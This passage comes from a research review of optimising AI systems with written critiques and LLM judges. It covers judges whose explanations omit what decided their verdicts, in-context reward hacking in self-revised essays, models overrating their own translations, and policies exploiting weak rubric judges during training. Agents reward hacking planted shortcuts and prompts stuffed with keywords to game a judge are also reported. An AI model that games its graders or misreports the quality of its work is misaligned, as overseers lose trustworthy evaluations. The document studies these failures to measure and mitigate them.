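Feedback Descent beat GRPO by about 17 points on HotpotQA and 21 on HoVer, with the same budget of attempts. Those gaps overstate the value of critiques, because Feedback Descent also edits a prompt while GRPO trains weights. MIPROv2 edits prompts using scores and still closes most of the gap on HotpotQA, so much of the advantage there seems to come from editing a prompt instead of training weights on a small budget. Text feedback has a clearer lead on HoVer. Lee and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from the GEPA paper instead of rerunning those methods.

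The drawing experiments test whether a critique helps an author who already knows the criteria. One group of drawings came from a model that had the judge's full rubric and tried to produce its best design. Feedback Descent started from the strongest of these and ran for five rounds. The judge preferred the revised drawings more than half the time in 19 of 20 combinations of subject and style, and every time in 13. It split evenly on the remaining one, a city skyline in ink wash.

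A critique can identify a specific fault, such as detached legs in a drawing, while a rubric for realistic anatomy only states that limbs should connect properly. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain from critiques to models being better at judging drawings than producing them, since a model can notice a detached leg more reliably than it can avoid drawing one. But the experiment's design partly ensures this gain, because a new drawing is kept only if the judge prefers it, and GPT-5-mini was the judge both during revision and in the final comparison. The win rates show that critiques improve the judge's verdict beyond what the rubric alone achieves, but only a reference judge could show whether the drawings improved as much.

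The best evidence on whether the text itself helps comes from an experiment by Lee and colleagues on designing drug-like molecules. A program scored each molecule by how well it should bind to a protein and how much it resembled a usable drug. The full method, which used both written comments and preferences, averaged 9.91 over six proteins. With the preferences but not the comments, it averaged 8.17, barely above the 8.13 for independent attempts with no feedback. When Lee and colleagues kept the comments but shuffled them between molecules, the average fell to 7.81. Shuffling doesn't change the amount of text, so the relevance of the comments matters more than their quantity.

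The gain averaged 1.74 but ranged from 0.36 on one protein to 4.76 on another. The comments also contained facts that no preference could convey, including chemical properties and similar known compounds, so the gain combines the effects of explanation and new information. TextGrad, an earlier text-based method, averaged only 7.89. Lee and colleagues attribute its weak result to showing the model only the latest feedback, without the history.

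Critiques can also change a model's weights. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to write a critique and mark good and poor passages in the answer. Each token (a word or part of a word) gets a reward of +1 in a good passage, −1 in a poor one and 0 elsewhere. In one example, the critique points out a detail missing from a summary, and the labels mark "first time author" as a poor phrase and "200 page unpublished novel" as a good one. An ordinary score would show only that something in the summary deserved a low mark.

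A critique doesn't have to be complete or fully accurate to be useful. *Text2Grad* reports better results in summarisation, coding and question answering than training on a single score. Yet on the summarisation data, its reward model found only 43% of the text that the reference labels marked as poor, and 58% of what it marked as poor matched those labels.

### Overfitting a test set through its feedback

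Richer feedback also makes a fixed test set less trustworthy. Suppose the shop keeps 1,000 customer questions for testing. The firm never sees them, but after each revision it learns how the chatbot did. Over several rounds, the firm could tune the chatbot to those particular questions, and its average on them would then be higher than its average on new customers.

If the firm had settled on its chatbot before seeing any feedback, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, would limit the chance of a large gap. For $n$ independent questions with results between 0 and 1, the test average exceeds the true average by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. After $k$ rounds of $b$ bits each, the firm has seen one of at most $2^{kb}$ possible sequences of feedback, and each could lead to a different final chatbot. Making the guarantee hold for all of them at once, with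 probability at least $1-\delta$, gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{kb\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $\ln(1/\delta)$ accounts for the chosen confidence and matters little after a few rounds of scores. Leaving it out, ten rounds on the 1,000 questions give these limits:

| Feedback per round | Maximum bits | Limit on overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 1 | 0.06 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 3.3 | 0.11 |
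| Three scores from 0 to 10 | 10.4 | 0.19 |
| 60-word critique | 300 | 1.02 |

At 95% confidence, the limit for scores rises from 0.107 to 0.114. The limit for critiques is vacuous because it is at least 1, and results between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than that. To get the same guarantee for critiques as for scores, the shop would need about 90,000 test questions.

Even if the theoretical limit on overfitting is too loose to be useful, overfitting may not occur. General advice such as "Check the returns rule before giving a deadline" should help with new questions as much as old ones. Overfitting is more likely when a critique mentions a particular customer's broken kettle, because the firm can then write an answer that suits only that case. The usual precaution is to test on a second set of questions not used in the revisions, as Lee and colleagues did for their prompt results.

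The formula also covers only overfitting to the sample. If the judge approves a fluent 60-day answer in the test, it will approve the same answer for new customers. The two averages then agree, and both are too high. More test questions won't reveal this, because the fault is in the judge.

### Did the judge apply the criteria it stated?

A language model's critique may leave out what decided its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attaching invented dates to pairs of answers, labelling one 1950 and the other 2025, then swapping the labels. On a set of factual explanations, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. For Claude 3 Haiku, judging creative writing, the difference was 71 points. Neither model ever mentioned the date in its reasons.

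Two of the six judges did mention the date. On the factual pairs, Gemma-3-27B mentioned it in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, they almost never mentioned it, and their verdicts still shifted. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with similar labels, found that the judges did not acknowledge them in any condition. Marioriyad and colleagues tested only 100 pairs per condition, and all their judges are well behind today's models.

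A judge's explanation can also change when its verdict doesn't. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small judges two paraphrases of the same summary and varied the labels that said what kind of system had written each. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the judges' explanations differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. In another test, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, and 30% to 55% of the explanations used language that fitted the padding. Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency raised that share to between 48% and 70%. These figures are rough, because they lack confidence intervals and rely on software to compare explanations, but they give a reason to doubt that listing criteria makes explanations more faithful.

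Newer judges follow explicit rules much better, but a rubric often has no rule for the hard cases. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two replies about travelling to a campus. One names two options and mentions the cost, while the other is short and picks a single option. The winner depends on how much each criterion counts, which the rubric doesn't specify.

In the main test, researchers gave six judges the exact results on five criteria and told them to declare no winner if the criteria conflicted. Without step-by-step reasoning, the judges picked winners in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a judge chose the same answer in both presentation orders, that answer had won more criteria, although the instructions banned majority voting. In a related test, judges with reasoning turned on broke the rule twice in 9,720 conflicts. But on ordinary text with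 no rule for trade-offs, GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, left out the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts, so a reader of those verdicts would know the criteria but not how the judge weighed them.

Another way to compare stated and applied criteria is to check how well a judge's scores on each criterion predict its overall verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calls this *schematic adherence*. In its results, as cited in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), the scores explained 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The unexplained variation could come from random noise or an unwritten criterion, and the percentage alone can't distinguish between them.

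A score for one criterion may reflect more than that criterion. In essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a *halo* effect, where a judge's scores for different traits move together more than the essays justify. The residual correlation averaged 0.26 across judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Whether models do this more than human markers depends on how one sets up the comparison. Either way, an applicant who loses marks for "depth" may be losing them because of the judge's general impression.

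### What an incomplete or unfaithful critique does to an optimiser

A correct explanation of a failure can still be poor advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing fails because their assets exceed the limit. A model explains this correctly. The family reduces its assets, reapplies and fails again, because it also owns a suitable home, which is a separate bar to admission. For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one true reason for a denial, no change to the facts they mentioned would have reversed it. Frontier models did far better, mentioning facts that could be changed to reverse the denial in 92% to 99% of cases with several reasons.

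Those decisions followed fixed rules, so Arunkumar could compute exactly which changes would work. The same problem can arise with a judge that requires several things at once. If a critique covers only one of three fatal faults, fixing that fault won't change a pass-or-fail verdict, and the optimiser may wrongly treat the advice as bad. A history of comments helps because the next critique may cover the second fault while the first is still on record.

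A partly unreliable critique can speed up an optimiser. When Lee and colleagues shuffled half of the comments in the molecule task, the method still beat preferences alone on all three proteins they tested. When they shuffled every comment, it did worse than preferences alone on two of the three. A judge's rationale probably resembles the half-shuffled comments, since it usually describes real features of the text even when something else decided the verdict.

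How much an unfaithful critique misleads an optimiser depends on whether the optimiser also sees verdicts. An applicant who reads one critique before resubmitting knows only the stated reasons, so she may work hard on something that never affected her score. A training algorithm that uses only scores ignores the stated reasons and can find the criteria the judge actually applies. *Text2Grad* takes its rewards from the passages that a critique marks, so it should push a model towards the stated criteria, though nobody seems to have tested this with a deliberately unfaithful judge.

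Feedback Descent uses both a judge's preferences and its written comments. Suppose the shop's judge prefers long replies but always praises "precision" in its comments. The chatbot's model reads the comments and adds exact dates and amounts. The judge prefers the drafts that are longer than the current best and rejects the shorter ones, even when they are more precise. The misleading comments waste some rounds, but the preferences keep selecting for length. A manager who reads the comments to find out what the chatbot is learning will see only requests for precision.

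## What happens when a model revises its work to satisfy its own critique?

Self-Refine showed that a model can revise its drafts using its own critique, without further training. The weights stay fixed, so anything the model learns during the process must be in the *context*, the text it reads before it writes. With each round, the context gains more drafts, comments and scores. When the scores rise over the rounds but true quality doesn't, researchers call it *in-context reward hacking*.

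### The essay experiment

The application-essay study by Jane Pan and colleagues is still the clearest test, because people scored the essays with the same rubric as the model that judged them. The researchers started with 23 essays collected in 2019, before chatbots could have written them. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, OpenAI models from 2023, was both author and judge. The judge scored each version from 1 to 10, overall and on each of the rubric's four criteria, and the author rewrote the essay five times.

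The author and the judge could each see either one or three previous rounds, giving four settings. With 23 essays in each setting, every model produced 92 trajectories of six versions. The researchers hired 23 annotators, all with humanities degrees or jobs teaching the humanities. Three of them rated each version, and no annotator saw two versions from the same trajectory. An "offline" judge, the same model with the same instructions, also scored each version without seeing the earlier rounds. The author never saw this judge's feedback.

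GPT-3.5's scores for the original essays were close to the human scores. As it rewrote the essays, its scores climbed well above the human ones, which stalled and then fell in the last round. When GPT-3.5 judged the same essays offline, without seeing the revisions that led to them, its scores stayed close to the human ones throughout.

The gap also depended on whether the author and judge had seen the same history. It was obvious when both saw one previous round, and larger when both saw three. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of history can't explain this, because the mismatched settings included more of it than the setting with one round each, where the gap did appear.

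Conventions (grammar and punctuation) was the only criterion on which GPT-3.5's essays kept improving by both the model's own scores and human scores. On the other criteria, human scores levelled off after one rewrite or fell in the last few rewrites. The effect was weaker for GPT-4, whose scores were higher than the human ones for the middle versions, but the human scores were rising again by the end.

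The sample GPT-3.5 trajectory that the researchers published shows how scores can rise without much improvement in the essay. In the essay, a student describes walking through a storm to a choral-speaking practice that hardly anyone attended. The judge gives it 5 for details and criticizes its lack of vivid sensory descriptions. The rewrite has the same wind, mud and headache in slightly different words, but the judge now praises its "vivid sensory descriptions" and gives it 8. The judge's feedback also recommends deeper reflection. The author adds two sentences about trust, motivation and collaboration after the essay's closing joke, and the score for depth rises from 7 to 9. In the next round, the author returns the same text unchanged, and the score for details drops from 9 to 7. A single example can't establish a pattern, but here the judge seems to reward the author for responding to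 its comments, and its scores are also noisy.

### Shared blind spots or shared history?

Jane Pan and colleagues propose that the author and judge misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model. If the model mistakes ornate wording for vivid detail, it adds ornate words as the author and rewards them as the judge. As the dialogue grows, the instructions that distinguish the two roles make up less of the context, which may make shared misreadings more likely. The rewrites then drift towards an essay that both roles wrongly treat as excellent.

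The offline judge complicates this explanation. It had the same weights, so a blind spot in the weights alone should have misled it too, and the history must also contribute. A judge that has its last comments in context may be scoring whether the author followed them. It may also give later drafts higher scores because revisions usually improve a draft.

*MaRGen* (2025), which describes a system for writing market research reports, raises that last worry about its own results. Its reviewer model gave higher scores in each round. A model that compared pairs of versions without knowing which came later still consistently preferred the later ones, so the order of the drafts can't fully explain the rise. However, this blind comparison also relied on a language model's judgment.

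Models also treat an error differently depending on where it appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave models identical errors, either as part of their own output or as someone else's. The models often corrected an error presented as someone else's but missed the same error in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average rate of 64.5% for this blind spot across fourteen open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error cut that rate by 89.3%. The models evidently could correct themselves but didn't by default. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models, including GPT-5, and found that models tend to rate their own code as more correct in the conversation where they wrote it than in a fresh one.

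Another possible explanation is that models simply favour their own style, but the evidence is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that judges favour their own outputs even with fully objective rubrics, though less than when they pick the better of two answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for how often a judge of similar ability would make the same mistakes. On a set of maths problems, this correction removed almost 99% of the apparent self-preference on average, which suggests that most of it came from judges' uncertainty about hard problems. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, however, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models still favoured themselves after the correction.

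If the session history causes the problem, a fresh session should help, while a blind spot in the weights requires a different judge. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh sessions with Claude Opus 4.6. The model reviewed 30 programs, documents and scripts it had produced, each with five planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review there. Only the fresh session's lead over the second review was statistically reliable. Song had at first claimed a clear advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records.

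The essay study can't be used to separate the effects of the remedies either, because it never used a different model as the judge. A different judge that read the whole dialogue might also drift. The study covers only one subjective task, and its models are now three years old. The lack of a significant gap in the mismatched settings doesn't prove there was no gap.

### When a model overrates its own corrections

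The same inflation appears in tasks with clearer right answers. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, on translation, maths, and writing text that had to include about 30 given words. They define *self-bias* as the average difference between the score a model gives its own output, $\hat\theta_i$, and the true quality, $\theta_i$:

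$$\text{self-bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i\big).$$

In one case, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence and scored its own translation, starting at 0 and subtracting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, down to −25. The sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are, but GPT-4 wrote about four rats without diabetes that had developed it. Over two revisions, it replaced "At this point" with "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" with "clarified" and then "elaborated". It never corrected the species, the age or the claim that the animals had developed diabetes, but it ended up giving itself a perfect score.

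Xu and colleagues also ran the loop with feedback from InstructScore, a separate model that could compare the translation with a correct one. InstructScore gave the location, type and severity of each error but not the correction, and GPT-4 then fixed nearly all of the errors.

| Draft | GPT-4's own score | Human score, own feedback | Human score, external feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −11 | −11 | −11 |
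| Second | −10 | −12 | −2 |
| Third | 0 | −11 | −1 |

GPT-4 could therefore write a better translation but couldn't find the faults by itself. The pattern also held in a sample of 50 Yoruba translations rated by one graduate student. Ten rounds of self-feedback raised GPT-4's self-bias from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, with no measurable gain in quality. An automatic measure did show gains in fluency and understandability, much as the application essays kept improving in grammar.

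Part of the rise in self-bias probably comes from the procedure, which kept a revision only if the model's score for it went up. Even a judge with random errors would then keep the versions it happened to overrate, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. But random errors wouldn't explain why GPT-4 gave its wrong translation a perfect score after changing only a few harmless words.

On the task with 30 required words, GPT-3.5 included every word in only about 2% of its first drafts. That share rose to about 20% by the fifth round and then stalled, while the model's own estimate of its progress rose much faster. In the LLaMA2 family, the self-bias of the 70-billion-parameter model levelled off after the fifth round of translation, but that of the two smaller models kept growing.

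A loop can also succeed at its stated goal and do damage elsewhere. Jane Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging. The tweets became more engaging and also more toxic, according to simulated readers. In the essay result, by contrast, the score stopped tracking what it was supposed to measure. Nobody had included toxicity in the tweet experiment's goal, so it is closer to the case of the shop's chatbot, which becomes clearer and more courteous by no longer checking the returns rule.

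### Does the problem persist in newer models?

Nobody seems to have repeated the essay experiment with models from 2025 or 2026 and human raters. The closest modern test is *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Rohan Alexander, 2026). Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each wrote data science projects, from downloading a dataset to writing a short paper about it. Each model also graded projects against a 26-item rubric. The writer got the score and comment for every item, along with a report on which scripts had run, and revised its project twice.

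Average scores rose from 59% to 76%. Models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than other models did. The graders didn't see the earlier rounds, so a shared dialogue can't have caused this gap. Noise is also a poor explanation, since one grader's repeated scores for the same project differed by only about 4 points on average. But where a model had also guided the revisions, part of the gap may exist because the writer followed that model's comments. The 9 points also don't measure inflation relative to people, because the comparison is with other models, which may share the grader's mistakes.

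Alexander also let the writers revise without any feedback. The graders other than Claude Haiku 4.5 gave those projects 74% on average, compared with 78% for projects revised with feedback. Most of the apparent benefit of criticism may therefore come from having more time to work. The results also depended heavily on the writer. Haiku 4.5 gained 46 points over the two revisions, while Opus 5.5 gained only 3, partly because it had less room to improve.

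Newer models may also stop changing a text before they can do it much harm. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each, with no written critique between revisions. With randomness minimised, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the last changed 0.03%. On average, the text stopped changing after two or three rounds.

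A Gemini model compared three versions of ten of these abstracts, picked the last version every time, and found no loss of meaning. Its average conciseness rating rose from 4.2 out of 5 for the first revision to 5.0 for the tenth, a large increase for so few edits. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether readers would notice the difference.

Developers still report rising scores from inside a loop as evidence of better work. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), a writer model revised stories for an editor model, and the average score from one small editor rose from 74% to 91%. The paper acknowledges that the editor might favour its own kind of writing, but cites a manual look at some examples and the scores from a different editor, Llama 3.1 8B, which rose even more and ended at 89%. But Llama's scores also come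 from inside the loop, and a chart of the scores for GPT-3.5's essays would have looked similar.

Inflation isn't inevitable in creative work, though. In *LLM Review* (2026), models revised stories after blind feedback from other models, and people rated the results on the judge's five criteria. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average difference between the judge's scores and theirs was at most 0.018. The correlations were only moderate, at 0.61 to 0.69, so the judge was less reliable on individual stories than on their average quality.

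### Where self-critique does help

Self-critique works better when a model can locate its mistakes. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from law, maths, the humanities and other fields. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. When the models had to decide for themselves what to fix, they improved very little over five attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%. Gemini reached 75.8% when it was given the full checklist but not told which items it had failed. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4% when it was told which items it had failed.

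These results support the idea that finding the fault is the main difficulty. But the checklist supplied both the feedback and the final score, so 98.4% mostly measures how well the model can satisfy a list it has been shown. When the researchers revealed only half of the items, the models fixed those but made little progress on the rest. A user who cared about the hidden half would have gained little from the revision, even though the score on the visible half rose rapidly.

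Mathematical proofs are a better case for self-critique, because a critic can point to a specific gap in an argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to verify proofs as well as write them. Its proofs improved substantially with more attempts, up to eight, and it could pick out its better ones. The developers measured this with their own verifier, so the exact gains deserve some caution. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a loop of checking and revising. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Huang and Yang used this loop with publicly available models and reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aletheia, a later system built on Google's Gemini, extended such loops to research mathematics.

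A check from outside the model removes much of the doubt. *M2F* (2026) translates mathematical texts into Lean, a language in which a program can verify proofs. A model proposes a change, and the system keeps it only if Lean confirms an improvement, otherwise restoring the old version. The translation experiment used almost the same rule, but its score came from the author instead of Lean. Rewording an invalid proof can't make Lean accept it, although Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original text.

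Running code is a similar kind of check, and it may matter more than the critique that comes with it. In Alexander's experiment, 79% of the final projects ran without errors after two rounds with feedback, compared with 80% after two rounds without it. The writers in both groups could run their own scripts. One writer, Gemini 3.8 Flash, went from 17 working projects out of 21 to 12 over the rounds with feedback.

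*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that a refinement loop is only as good as its source of feedback. It cites earlier work in which models largely failed to correct their own reasoning without outside help and sometimes made their answers worse. Asking for more self-examination doesn't necessarily fix this. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and had some agents judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it. Reward hacking occurred in 56.3% of runs with these self-assessments and 55.6% of runs without them.

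The damage from a bad critique also depends on whether its effects persist. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a misleading critique in one conversation may spoil one answer, while a misleading instruction in a saved prompt affects every later answer that uses it. People can at least read a saved prompt and restore an older version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case of a misleading saved instruction in a working system that looks for software defects. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so an optimiser changed the prompt to make every explanation open with a standard passage full of them. The judge's pass rate for the explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change.

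## What does a model learn when a rubric or its own judgement is the training reward?

Training changes the policy's weights, so nobody can read what the policy learned or delete one piece of it, as they could with an instruction in a saved prompt. Training also optimizes against the judge far more than five rewrites of an essay do. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy went through 12,519 questions five times and wrote 16 answers to each question every time, so the judge graded about a million answers.

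### How a verdict becomes a reward

Each question comes with its own rubric of $d$ criteria, and criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$. A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. The judge reads the question, the answer and the rubric, then returns a verdict $g_k$ for each criterion, which is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud and colleagues combine the verdicts into one reward:

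$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose the shop gives 5 points for stating the 30-day limit, 2 for telling the customer to bring her receipt and 1 for thanking her, and sets a weight of −4 on promising an exception that the returns rule doesn't contain. A curt reply that states only the limit earns 9 of 12 possible points, 5 for the limit and 4 for not promising an exception, so its reward is 0.75. A warm reply that does everything else right but invents an exception earns 8 points, for a reward of 0.67. If the judge overlooks the exception, the warm reply's reward rises to 1.0. An empty reply gets 0.33 because it doesn't promise an exception.

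The training algorithm then compares answers to the same question. GRPO, short for *group relative policy optimisation*, is the usual choice. If the policy writes $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, each answer gets an *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that question.

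Subtracting the mean cancels any mistake that the judge makes equally on every answer. If the judge credits every reply with mentioning the receipt, whether or not it does, the policy gains nothing by mentioning it or leaving it out. Mistakes are harmful when they depend on some feature of the answer. If the judge overlooks invented exceptions only in warm replies, the policy learns to be warm when it invents them.

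Dividing by the standard deviation can turn even a slight preference into a large advantage. Suppose 15 of 16 answers tie and the last one scores a little higher because the judge likes its closing phrase. That answer's advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, about 3.9, whether the phrase added 0.01 or 0.5 to the score. In practice, the other answers rarely tie exactly, so a larger bonus does produce a larger advantage.

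### Models that grade themselves

Constitutional AI already drew part of its reward from a model's own choices between answers. In some newer methods, the policy, or a copy of it, grades answers against the rubric for each question. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) is one example. Developers of the strongest models have a reason to do this, because they have no stronger model to use as a judge. But a model can badly overrate its own work, as the application essays and the Yoruba translations showed.

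The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes self-judging in a large commercial model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For tasks such as creative writing, K2 writes several responses and ranks them by comparing them in pairs. It uses three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics express the values the developers want in an assistant, human annotators write others for particular instructions, and "prescriptive" rubrics are meant to eliminate reward hacking. Opening with praise and justifying the response are easy ways to make an answer look good to a judge, and according to a tutorial by DigitalOcean, a cloud company, the prescriptive rubrics ban both.

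K2's developers also keep training the judge on tasks with checkable results, such as maths and code, and expect the improvement to carry over to tasks without such results. K2 may weigh most of the rubrics against what the report calls its "internal priors", so a list of the written rubrics wouldn't fully describe what the training rewards. K2's benchmark scores reflect the whole training process, so they don't measure how well judgement learned on maths transfers to stories.

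Self-critique can also help train models on tasks with checkable answers. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) adds written critiques to GRPO's numerical rewards and tests the models mostly on mathematical problems. When the model critiqued its own answers, the average share of problems it solved on the first attempt was 4.5% higher than with a version of GRPO without critiques.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, tested self-judging where no answer key exists. They wanted a model to write better research plans, but running every proposed experiment to score the plans would have been far too slow. One language model extracted research goals from published papers, with rubrics for grading plans, and another picked the best example from each paper. Each final rubric had ten items. The policy, Qwen3-30B, saw only the goal. The judge, a frozen copy of the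 same model, also saw the rubric and a reference solution.

This setup relies on giving the judge information that the policy lacks. The policy has to work out that a plan needs, say, a test for overfitting, while the judge only has to check whether the plan includes one. For each rubric item, the judge checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and no costlier than necessary, and listed any violations. An item counted only if the judge listed none. The reward was the share of items that counted, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or had the wrong format. Early runs without a length limit had produced much longer plans.

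The judge's scores rose throughout training. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used for the reward, agreed with the judge's at first but began to diverge around step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was fooling the judge. The judge rated the plans as more cost-efficient over time, while Claude rated them as less so.

Goel and colleagues therefore used the policy from step 100 for their main test. They asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with those of the untrained model on 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and rated them 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model's. The trained model's plans won 72.5% of comparisons on soundness and 73.4% on likely results, but only 36.4% on feasibility, which fits Claude's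 criticism about cost.

So self-graded gains can hold up with human readers, at least for a while. The experts never saw plans generated after step 120, and nothing from the self-judging model indicated that training should stop. The researchers used Claude's scores to pick step 100. Claude had also selected the training examples and was one of the three judges in the automated tests on medical papers and new preprints, so those tests are less independent than the human one.

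In a smaller experiment, Goel and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy without the KL divergence penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point. Removing the penalty raised the share of items that Claude considered satisfied from 23.3% to 29.7%. They read some of the plans and found more specific details and fewer unsupported claims, so in that run the penalty seems to have mostly prevented real improvement.

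### How much difference does a better judge make?

Mahmoud and colleagues measured more directly how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. The policy saw only the questions. In each subject, one run used a weak training judge and another used a strong one, with all other settings the same. Their reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, three frontier models from different companies.

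They first tested candidate judges on the untrained policy's answers, then chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. The table also includes Qwen3-30B, from the same family as the model that graded itself in the research-plan experiment.

| Judge | Medicine: agreed with panel majority | Medicine: wrongly credited | Science: agreed with panel majority | Science: wrongly credited |
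|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

Qwen3-30B rarely withheld credit wrongly, but it gave credit that the panel wouldn't have given on more than a third of the medical criteria. Goel and colleagues had noticed the same leniency. They told their judge to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it, which brought its scores closer to those of larger models.

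To separate real progress from the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which an answer had just started to earn credit. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Let $N_{i,k}=1$ if the training judge credits criterion $k$ of question $i$ now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_{i,k}=1$ if all three panel members reject it now. Both are 0 otherwise. The *exploitation rate* is

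$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}.$$

If newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria that make up 9 of that weight, the rate is 45%. This estimate is cautious because all three members must reject a criterion for it to count.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The weak judge's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

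The increase in the share of new credits that are wrong is better evidence of exploitation than the share itself. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria before training, yet 39% of its new credits were already wrong at the start. Criteria that switch from "not met" to "met" probably include many borderline cases that the judge grades inconsistently, so errors are more common among them. But the share can also increase for two reasons. The policy may be exploiting more mistakes, or it may have already made the easy improvements, leaving few real gains.

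A separate test supports the first explanation, at least in part. On HealthBench, the benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. By this measure, most of what the policy learned from the weak judge was still useful.

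Neither run scored close to the untrained model with the rubric in its instructions. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when it had the medical criteria, about twice the best score from training with the weak judge. In science, it scored 0.65 with the criteria, compared with a best of 0.36 from training. The model could already write most of the required content but needed the rubric to identify it. Training therefore has to teach it, in large part, what a grader is likely to want.

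The panel isn't clearly a better judge than the strong training judge. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical experts' verdicts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on macro-F1, a combined accuracy measure, while the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Some of the 15% to 21% of credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. The contrast between the weak and strong judges is much harder to attribute to panel errors, although each configuration was run only once because of the cost.

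### How judges credit what isn't there

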